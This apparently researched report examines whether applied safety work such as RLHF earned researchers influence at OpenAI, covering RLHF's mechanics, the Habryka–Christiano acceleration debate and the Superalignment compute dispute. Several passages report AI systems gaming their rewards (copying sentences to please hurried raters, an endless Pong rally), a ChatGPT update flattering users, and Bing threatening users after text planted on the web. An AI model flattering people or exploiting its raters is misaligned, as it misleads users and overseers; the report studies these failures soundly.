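# Applied AI safety work as a route to influence over developers and policymakers

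## What the claim is and how it could be tested

Applied AI safety work is research on techniques or tests that developers use on real AI models. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Several researchers who developed RLHF feared that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Companies wanted RLHF because it made their models more useful to customers.

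That overlap led to an argument about strategy. People who worry about catastrophic risk have little say over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, or over the governments that might regulate them. If some of these people make things that developers want, they may earn credibility, then jobs and information, and eventually a say in what a company builds and releases. On this view, people who avoid working on products would get less of all that.

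In this report, the opposite of applied safety work is product-distant work, meaning theory, argument or advocacy that developers do not use in building or selling models. Examples include a proof about how an idealised rational agent would treat its own off switch and a campaign for a moratorium. Applied and product-distant work can both aim at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

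Three more terms need definitions because people often use them interchangeably. A person or group has *standing* when decision-makers take them seriously as competent. For example, a safety researcher has standing when an engineering manager who doesn't fear extinction from AI asks her to check a training run. *Access* is a job, a meeting, information or use of a model that outsiders generally lack, such as an external tester's two weeks with a model before its release. A person or group has *influence* when a decision differs from what it would have been without them. Suppose a company planned to release a model in May but delayed it until July after reading the tester's findings. The tester had influence if the company would otherwise have released the model in May, whether or not the delay did any good.

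### Ajeya Cotra's version of the argument

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the argument its clearest early statement in 2021, when she proposed research on what she called narrowly superhuman models. These are models with the potential to outperform some group of people at some task, if someone can get them to do it. Her example was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. It had been trained on so much medical text that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it was more likely to imitate them. Cotra wanted researchers to get the best advice the model could give, and to find ways of checking whether they had succeeded, using human judges who knew less about medicine than the model did. She regarded this as practice for the long-term problem of supervising systems more capable than any human.

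Most of her case rests on the value of that practice, and the influence argument is a small part of it. She wrote that pioneering such work could advance the careers and influence of people concerned with existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster), because the results and demonstrations would be impressive by conventional standards. She thought this could tip the decision, but she would not support the work purely to advance careers. Other things being equal, she preferred that people focused on long-run risk get the recognition for it, but this too mattered less to her than the work's merits.

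Cotra contrasted work on large models with conceptual research, the pen-and-paper mixture of mathematics and philosophy that then made up much of the alignment field. Conceptual research often looks for a single solution that would hold for systems of any capability. Cotra described it as foggy and hard to make progress on without a particular kind of taste. She thought funders and peers could judge work on large models more easily, so junior researchers could get better mentoring. She also thought it would be easier to produce something that the wider machine learning community found persuasive. She wanted the resulting models to be useful enough to become products with some design and engineering.

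Cotra conceded that the same property has a drawback, because exciting demonstrations are much more likely than written arguments to attract investment in AI. She lowered her enthusiasm somewhat for this reason, and critics of RLHF have since made the objection much more forcefully. She also left open which decisions the influence would affect. The claim that applied work gives researchers a say over releases, or over what governments do, goes further than anything she wrote in 2021 and needs its own evidence.

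### The research argument is a different argument

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, published a defence of it in 2023 that barely mentions influence. He argued that researchers cannot work productively on the harder problems of alignment until somebody has the simple solution running. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot errors, and training still depends on learning from expensive human judgements. Building the simple version also shows how it fails, which researchers could only guess at from theory. Christiano held that each project needs its own argument that it addresses a failure that matters, because progress on RLHF does not automatically count as progress on alignment.

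One of his points does concern persuasion. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on costly human evaluations, so they weren't interested in the approach's deeper flaws. A researcher who warns that RLHF would leave some speculative problem unsolved convinces few people if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. But this point is about evidence and has little to do with who presents it. Once the technique exists, anyone can point to its failures, including people who opposed building it.

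A further reason came up in 2022, in the discussion of a later essay in which Cotra argued that training on human feedback alone would probably end in an AI takeover. A reader asked why safety-minded people had worked on this kind of training at all. The answer was partly that other alignment methods build on human feedback and that researchers need it as a baseline for comparison. The other part concerned company culture. Safety researchers wanted to move the laboratories away from an approach they considered worse, which was to train models on automated rewards, such as predicting the next word, winning games or proving theorems, and wait for them to become clever enough to be helpful.

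If RLHF worked, it influenced developers directly by changing what engineers did. It could succeed completely without giving the researchers behind it a say in anything else. Conversely, a technique of little value for alignment could advance the careers of several researchers. So judging the quality of RLHF as research can neither support nor refute the influence argument.

### Does contributing first earn the right to dissent?

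The influence argument closely resembles a theory from social psychology. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, set out to explain why leaders seem both to uphold their group's norms and to change them. He proposed that each member holds a stock of "idiosyncrasy credit", the good impressions that other members have of him, which determines how far he can deviate before the group punishes him. Competence at the group's main activity adds to this credit, as do outside qualities such as rank in a wider group, and deviation reduces it. A member who conforms early and shows competence can therefore deviate more later. In a company whose main activity is building models, a researcher who improves the models should build up credit faster than one who writes about idealised agents.

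Several details of the theory make it harder to use as a career plan. Hollander warned that ample credit need not lead to influence, because the person who has it may never deviate from the group's norms. A person has separate credit in each group, which suggests that respect inside a laboratory may count for little in a ministry. Rising status also brings new expectations of the role, and a leader who breaks them can lose credit quickly. Most importantly, people must conform as well as show competence in the early phase. If a safety researcher raises no objection for two years, an observer cannot tell whether she is building up credit or has been captured, meaning that she has drifted towards the interests of the organisation she meant to influence.

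Hollander's paper is theoretical. The classic experiment on the other side, by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux in 1969, found that a minority could influence a group by being consistent, without conforming first. The textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* describes the design. Groups of six, each including two confederates of the experimenters, judged the colour of 36 blue slides. When the confederates called every slide green, 8.42 per cent of the real participants' answers were "green", and 32 per cent of the participants gave that answer at least once. When the confederates called only 24 of the slides green, the share of green answers fell to 1.25 per cent. Afterwards the participants judged ambiguous blue-green slides alone, and those who had sat with the consistent pair were especially inclined to call them green.

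So people who dissent from the start can move a majority a little. In another experiment, which tested the two accounts against each other, dissent worked best when the dissenter had first agreed with the majority, according to *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*. This is only modest support for contributing first, because agreeing with people is not the same as making something they need, and because laboratory groups have little at stake. Stakes seem to matter. Trout, Maass and Kenrick (1992), whose study also appears in *Conformity and Deviance*, had students read arguments for compulsory final examinations. Some of the students believed the arguments came from a minority on campus. The minority's arguments persuaded students when the examinations would start too late to affect them, but mostly provoked objections and changed no opinions when the students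 would have to take the examinations themselves. A decision to delay a company's own product seems closer to the examination study than to the slides, because the people deciding would bear the consequences.

### Four links from a technique to a decision

Applied work gives its authors influence in the proposed way only if four things happen, each partly because of the one before.

| Link | What has to happen | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
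|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Developers use the technique or test on models they release | Company documents that describe its use; adoption by rival companies | Citations, praise, a pilot project |
| Standing | Those who decide come to regard its authors as competent | Requests for advice from people who do not share their fears | Esteem among other safety researchers |
| Access | The authors get posts, meetings, information or models that outsiders lack | Contracts, appointments, tests before release, and the terms on which a company can end them | A photograph with a minister; an advisory board that never meets |
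| Changed decision | A company or government decides differently because of them | A record of the earlier plan; a cost that the decision-maker accepted | A statement that safety is a priority |

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The 70% is only illustrative, but it shows how someone can be right to expect progress at every step and still be wrong about the final outcome.

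When a researcher becomes head of a safety team or joins a government institute, the appointment counts as influence only if it leads to a later decision that would otherwise have been different. Onlookers count the appointment itself as a success because it is easy to see, but the researcher may lack the authority to change decisions, or may make the same ones anyone else in the post would have made. Companies also choose whom to promote, and may pass over the people most likely to object. A company can also appoint a respected safety researcher for the sake of appearances. This is a form of safety-washing, which means using safety work to look responsible without making the sacrifices that responsibility requires. Such an appointment helps the company's reputation more than it helps safety.

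A decision that the company wanted to make anyway fails the same test. A developer that adopts RLHF, for instance, gets a more useful model and gives up nothing, so adoption is very weak evidence that the people who proposed it have influence. Cotra answered the suspicion that her own proposal was profit-seeking under another name with a design she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which some people are better than the model and others are worse. They then try to train the model with help from only the weaker group, and use the experts to check the result. For example, people who cannot write code would help train a coding model. No company chasing revenue would start there, since it could hire programmers to rate the code. If a developer nevertheless pays for sandwiching on a large scale, somebody has probably persuaded it to do so.

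This creates a trade-off for the influence argument. Companies more readily adopt safety work that is close to what they would have paid for anyway, but its adoption is weaker evidence of influence. Adoption of work that a company would never have paid for is stronger evidence, but doing such work is a worse way to gain standing with the company.

Judging any of this requires estimating what would have happened if safety-minded people had not done the work. Cotra made such an estimate for a 2020 paper in which Christiano's team at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. She guessed that without Christiano, there might have been nothing of similar scale and quality for another year or so. That is a sensible kind of estimate for a research result, but an estimate of influence has to concern a decision. It is harder to estimate what a company would otherwise have decided,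 because companies seldom publish the plans they abandoned.

### Other explanations for the same success

If someone who worked on RLHF later runs a safety department, advises a government and sees a release delayed, their applied safety work may not have contributed to any of these outcomes.

When an individual safety researcher gains influence, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is prestige from capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Christiano has said that he took part in early language model training at OpenAI as well as in RLHF, and he is not unusual. Executives may respect such a person for the capabilities work rather than the safety work. If colleagues who did only safety work rose as far, the safety work probably contributed.

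Personal networks matter in a field this small. Cotra thanked Christiano, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, for comments on her 2021 draft. People who already read one another's drafts may hire and consult one another regardless of what they have built. If friends of the same founders got similar posts without having done applied work, friendship explains the posts better than applied work does.

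Money can buy access directly. Open Philanthropy's early $30 million grant to OpenAI brought a seat on the company's board without relying on any safety technique. Investors can ask for more than a seat, as SoftBank did when it made part of an investment in OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's structure. When a donor or investor backs a safety researcher, the terms of the funding are worth examining before the researcher's publications.

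Public alarm could explain why applied researchers gain influence, and the timing of invitations can help test this. After a frightening incident or a startling new product, politicians look for experts and companies look for reassurance, and they may contact anyone with a reputation in AI safety. If they contacted theorists and campaigners in the same month as applied researchers, alarm explains the contact better than applied work does. Applied work might still determine who gets invited back.

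Commercial interests make the last link especially hard to establish. A company may have commercial reasons to delay a faulty product, restrict a model that criminals could abuse, or welcome a rule that burdens smaller competitors. Safety staff may be present for all of these decisions without having caused any of them. To separate their influence from commercial motives, researchers need cases where the safer choice meant giving up something the company wanted, such as revenue or its lead over a rival, and where a competitor under similar pressure but without safety staff chose differently.

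## Human feedback training at OpenAI, 2017 to 2022

It is easy to show that OpenAI adopted RLHF. In 2017, researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Several of the people who developed it rose to senior posts. It is much harder to say whether they rose because of it, and whether their work made AI safer or mainly brought powerful AI closer.

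### How the technique works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. Training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. This suits chess, where a win is easy to score. But nobody can write a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a good summary, and a program trained on a rough formula tends to satisfy the formula without doing what people wanted. Having a person score every attempt is also impractical when the program needs thousands of hours of practice.

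RLHF avoids most of this cost by training a second program to predict what people would say. It has three steps:

1. People compare outputs. The model produces two or more answers to the same request and a person picks the best one. People find this easier than giving marks, and they do it more consistently.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model takes an answer and returns a number. Developers adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
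3. Developers train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

To fit the reward model, developers need to turn its numbers into predictions about people's choices. If answer A gets the reward r(A) and answer B gets r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

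where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

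The reward model's error on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The error is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, if the person picked A, and −ln(0.27), about 1.31, if they picked B, so picking B changes the reward model more. Fitting the model means minimizing the total error over thousands of comparisons.

The drift penalty exists because the reward model has only seen answers like those the original model gives. Far from these its scores are unreliable, and training would steer the model towards whatever strange text it happens to overrate. So the reward that developers use in the third step is

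r(answer) − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

where the two probabilities are how likely the model is to give that answer now and how likely it was at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 of its reward.

### Backflips and copied sentences

Christiano had written about the idea since 2015 and started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using an algorithm to simulate the human judgements in the first project. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. OpenAI did the work jointly with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without showing the systems the score.

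Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward in eight tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Q*bert, the system never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because its short clips are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it outperformed a system trained on the real score because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although it was unclear how to write a reward formula for a backflip.

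Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. The price was the important figure in the technique's history because it countered the common objection that human judgement was too expensive.

The experiments also gave an early warning of how this kind of training can fail. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning and none during training, one system that played Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

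Christiano wanted to move on to language. He built a prototype with his colleague Alec Radford in mid-2017, but the language models of the time weren't good enough for it to look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team in 2018. That team's paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and added the drift penalty from earlier work on dialogue by Jaques and colleagues. Simple changes of style needed little data. After 5,000 comparisons, the model continued stories in a happier or more vivid way, and people preferred its version to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

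After 60,000 comparisons, raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but this result was misleading because the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a rater in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. Raters even slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source, unchanged, to anything the model wrote. Ziegler and colleagues admitted that they had not detected the problem while collecting the data.

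Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. In the team's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred summaries from a model trained on 64,832 human comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The advantage came partly from the feedback models' longer summaries, but after a correction for length, a larger feedback model's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time.

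Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize summaries for the reward model's score. As they weakened the drift penalty, the summaries at first improved and then got worse, until the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people liked less.

### From a research team to a product

By Christiano's account, the 2020 paper polished the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members of his team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to go back to theory, and Jan Leike took over what remained of the original group.

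The result was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and gave them requests, most of which customers had typed into OpenAI's test page for an earlier version. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 requests, and these rankings were used to train the reward model.

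Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given some examples of what to do. In tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to broader human values.

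OpenAI also measured the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on other tasks that comes with making a model better behaved. RLHF made GPT-3 worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing some of the original training back in removed most of the loss. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, led the team that built it, as far as Christiano knew. ChatGPT used the same general method as InstructGPT, adapted to conversation, and anyone could try it for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and said they could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

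### What became of the 2017 authors

If applied safety work leads to influence, the six people who wrote the 2017 paper should be among the first to show it.

| Author | In 2017 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI | Founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Researcher at DeepMind | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2021 and co-led its Superalignment team from 2023; joined Anthropic in 2024 |
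| Tom Brown | No affiliation given on the paper | First author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Miljan Martic | Researcher at DeepMind | Co-wrote a 2018 paper on reward models; no widely known senior post |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | DeepMind's chief AGI scientist |
| Dario Amodei | Christiano's manager at OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and became its chief executive |

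The list is weak evidence that safety work led to influence. Legg had helped to found DeepMind in 2010 and already had influence there without the paper. Amodei was already managing people. He and Brown later did prominent work on GPT-3, a capabilities project that would have made them well known without RLHF. All six also joined a small industry before it grew enormously, and early employees in such industries tend to reach senior posts whatever they worked on. Jack Clark, whom Christiano and colleagues thanked for reading a draft, came from journalism, worked on policy at OpenAI and also co-founded Anthropic. Martic has as much credit for the influential paper as the others but no comparable public role.

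The remaining cases are Leike and Christiano. Leike's fits the influence argument best, because his first post at OpenAI was running the team that had developed RLHF, and he later led a larger safety team. Christiano spent three years working on theory and building an organisation that tested models before he took his government post, so his RLHF work is only one possible reason for the appointment.

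The table also shows that when OpenAI made its most consequential decision, to release ChatGPT in November 2022, Leike was the only one of the six who worked there. Christiano had left nearly two years earlier. Most of those who had earned any standing inside the company by making its models useful had moved elsewhere.

### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

Some people who share Christiano's fears think that ChatGPT's release did great harm and that RLHF made the release possible. The fullest debate about this was in early 2023, between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

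Habryka thought RLHF was more or less the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that ChatGPT's impact was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of that. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that, if so, people with commercial motives would already have been working on it.

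Christiano replied that RLHF had contributed much less. He said the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was free, easy to use and aimed directly at the public, whereas earlier models had mainly reached developers through a programming interface. He thought OpenAI would have had much the same success with a model trained to imitate good dialogues. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, but he thought they would have soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released. He accepted that one could reasonably call releasing ChatGPT a very destructive decision, but thought it was wrong to count it as $10 billion of investment that would not otherwise have happened.

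Part of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka and Christiano compared definitions. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including what large technology companies spent internally, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. Christiano then estimated that without the release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at powerful AI than most investment, and he gave some weight to the possibility that the race between companies would make a huge difference. He worried even more about the number of competitors, since he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing laboratories and expected regulation to be harder with both of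 them committed.

Both figures concern the release of ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, it brought powerful AI forward by one or two months. Christiano's estimate for himself, which he called a wild guess, was far lower. He thought his RLHF research and his part in early language model training from 2017 to 2020 had together sped up AI by a few days. That would still put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI the most, though not among the top ten. He thought any harm safety-minded people had done at OpenAI came more from helping to train the language models than from RLHF.

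OpenAI had released two versions of the same model that allow a rough comparison of how much RLHF contributed. The older version had learned by imitating answers that human reviewers rated highly. Its successor, released a few days before ChatGPT, used full RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons and called the difference real but modest. Another participant had found the older version unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better on the first day. OpenAI did not guarantee that the two versions had learned from the same data, and the older one also depended on human ratings, so it can't show what a model without human feedback would have been like.

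Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a baseline that had only imitated demonstrations. That is a substantial advantage, but InstructGPT was trained on rankings as well as demonstrations. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on more and better demonstrations, bought with the money that had gone to rankings. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted to run this comparison for summaries but could not afford it. So neither Christiano, who claimed that imitation worked nearly as well, nor Habryka, who denied it, could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

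In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users, and sometimes called itself Sydney. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as new evidence for his side. He argued that, if the guess was right, a company using the next best method had ended up with an economically unviable product. This shifted the argument from the quality of a model's best answers to that of its worst, which matters more to a large company with a reputation to protect.

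The Bing episode makes Habryka's view somewhat more likely but doesn't prove it, because the whole inference depended on a guess about Microsoft's methods. Other participants replied that Microsoft had just done a poor job. The Bing chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without full RLHF, including one of Google's, did not. It also read web pages, and some users planted text online for it to find, an attack that ChatGPT didn't face at the time. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair the chatbot with more imitation and no RLHF, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

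Christiano also had a reply that doesn't depend on the size of the effect. He argued that if safety researchers had kept RLHF off the market, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would have risen faster once they found out, undoing most of the benefit of the delay. This assumes that safety research gains little from a few extra months before the boom. He defended that assumption by arguing that most useful safety work will happen when models are close to being dangerous. He also compared keeping AI unhelpful to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes remain painful and voters resent them.

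### Would someone else have done it?

One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because developers would have adopted it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that it matters whether something happens sooner and in what form. Nearly all scientific work makes a difference in this way, because someone else would eventually have made almost any discovery. If the work did bring some harm forward, that still has to be weighed against the benefits it brought forward.

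Cotra's guess that the 2020 paper appeared about a year sooner than it otherwise would have is plausible given earlier research. Other groups had trained systems on human comparisons since at least 2011, though on much simpler tasks. While Ziegler and colleagues were working on their 2019 paper, Böhm and colleagues independently learned a reward function from 2,500 human ratings of summaries and used it to train a model. The idea was therefore available to anyone. OpenAI's team contributed larger models, many more human judgements and careful management of raters, all of which a company with a product to sell could have paid for.

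A year's head start in 2020 does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT came a year early. Christiano said that his team did the work before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. He gave the example of Schulman, who turned to language models after GPT-3's success and who Christiano thought would have built something equally good. Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano, and pointed out that, as far as he knew, the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI. Habryka has the better evidence on this point. If RLHF had been an obvious way to make money in 2021, a company without safety researchers would probably have scaled it up.

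The later RLHF would otherwise have come, the more credit safety-minded researchers can claim for the head start in studying it, and the more blame they bear for the acceleration. Habryka complained that, when describing the work's benefits, its defenders had claimed over the years that it would not have happened without them. Christiano said that he personally had always expected someone to do it.

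He conceded that the early start had been worth less than he hoped. RLHF was meant to be a step towards more ambitious methods such as debate. He had expected these to become interesting with models the size of a small version of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the intervening years on something else. A commenter had suggested this division of labour in 2022, since companies needed RLHF for their products and would pay for it anyway.

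Replaceability affects the influence argument differently, because a technique that others would soon have developed can still give real standing to whoever develops it first. Suppose that an engineer with no interest in catastrophic risk would have developed RLHF a few months later. The technical contribution of Christiano's team would then be small, but without it the engineer would have got the recognition, the invitations and perhaps Leike's job. Cotra made a related point when she argued that it matters who does such work and why, because people worried about long-run risk would keep looking for ways to connect it to that problem. Gaining that standing is the best argument for working on something companies want anyway, though it depends on people worried about long-run risk using their standing to make different decisions from the engineer's.

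### Does RLHF hide problems?

Training on human approval teaches a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to people. Critics fear that this removes the symptoms of a problem but not the cause. A company could then sell a model that behaves well wherever raters can check it, and feel less need to understand why.

Christiano accepted that some behaviour looks fine and isn't, but disagreed about the implications. Researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the raw behaviour. They can also train a model on the judgements of deliberately weak raters, then have better raters check whether it learned to mislead the weak ones. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that safety researchers worry about. On the concern about false security, he argued that companies would have used RLHF or some cruder fix as soon as a visible problem cost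 them money. He thought it unrealistic to expect that leaving superficial problems alone would force anyone to look for deep solutions.

The papers partly support him. Ziegler and colleagues found that their model was exploiting the habits of hurried raters, and the next team changed how it worked with raters as a result. But the researchers found this by reading the summaries, which anyone can compare with the Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to notice and have worse consequences. The copying episode gives little reassurance about tasks where the researchers can't judge the answer either.

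Something similar happened on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to the model behind ChatGPT made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that previously limited flattery. The company's tests and user trials had looked good, and it had released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The public noticed the flattery quickly, as Christiano would have predicted for a visible problem. But it had passed the company's checks because the people giving the feedback liked it, which is what the critics had feared.

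By then human feedback was standard across the industry, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their chatbots. Companies had also begun to replace parts of it. From late 2022 Anthropic used an AI model, guided by written principles, to make many of the comparisons about harmful answers that people used to make. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others trained models to reason at length by automatically rewarding them for correct mathematical answers and for code that passed its tests. DeepSeek still used a reward model based on human preferences at a later stage, to make the answers helpful and harmless. Companies were still combining the two methods in 2026, using people's judgements to shape how a model talks and what it refuses, and automatic checks for much of the progress in mathematics and programming.

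Some safety researchers had hoped that RLHF would displace automated rewards, and for several years it largely did, because human feedback was the most practical way to make a language model useful. When automated rewards began to produce models that were better at mathematics and programming, the companies that had adopted RLHF started using automated rewards again.

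## OpenAI's safety teams after ChatGPT

Jan Leike had helped to make InstructGPT and was still at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT. If safety researchers gain influence over a company's decisions by making its products useful, Leike should have had some during the next year and a half, when OpenAI's safety and product teams were competing for the same chips.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of working out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's earlier team had studied RLHF, as well as AI systems that help people evaluate other AI or that do alignment research themselves. Most of that team's members moved to Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches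 Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI also promised to spend 20% of the compute (processing power) it had secured by July 2023 on the problem over the next four years. Leike wrote at the time that this was not a small amount. But the amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more chips. If capacity doubled every year, for example, the pledged compute would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment had no clear claim to all of it.

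Whatever the promise meant, the team seems to have received little compute. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute. They said the team got a much smaller allowance from the regular computing budget, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In another report that month, summarised by the news digest OODA Loop, a team member said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount, and that this held up the research.

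The sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, and some may have been behind both reports. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the claims. Its four-year promise still had three years to run, but that would not explain why it refused modest requests from a team with such an ambitious deadline.

OpenAI gave up nothing by announcing the promise, and it used the same announcement to invite machine learning researchers to apply for jobs. Keeping the promise would have left it fewer chips for products and for training new models. The promise is therefore weak evidence that Leike had influence, and the refusals are fairly strong evidence that he had little influence over the budget.

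### Formal power and the board dispute

OpenAI's board had legal powers that Leike lacked. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Sutskever was one of the four directors behind the decision. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days.

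Three days after the dismissal, Sutskever wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. Two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever stayed out of public view until he announced his departure in May 2024.

Few people at OpenAI had more technical standing than Sutskever, who also had a vote on the board. His standing and his vote were not enough to keep Altman out, because the directors' power depended on employees who were free to leave and had other jobs to go to. The employees also stood to lose money, since a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. Leike himself called on the board to resign.

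The dispute is a poor test of whether safety researchers could win an argument, because the board did not cite any safety decision as its reason for firing the chief executive. But it probably weakened Superalignment, because the team's more senior leader had just lost a fight with the chief executive, who controlled its budget.

### Leike's resignation and the teams that remained

Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. He said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had come second to "shiny products". He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture,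 as Goldman (2024) reported. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

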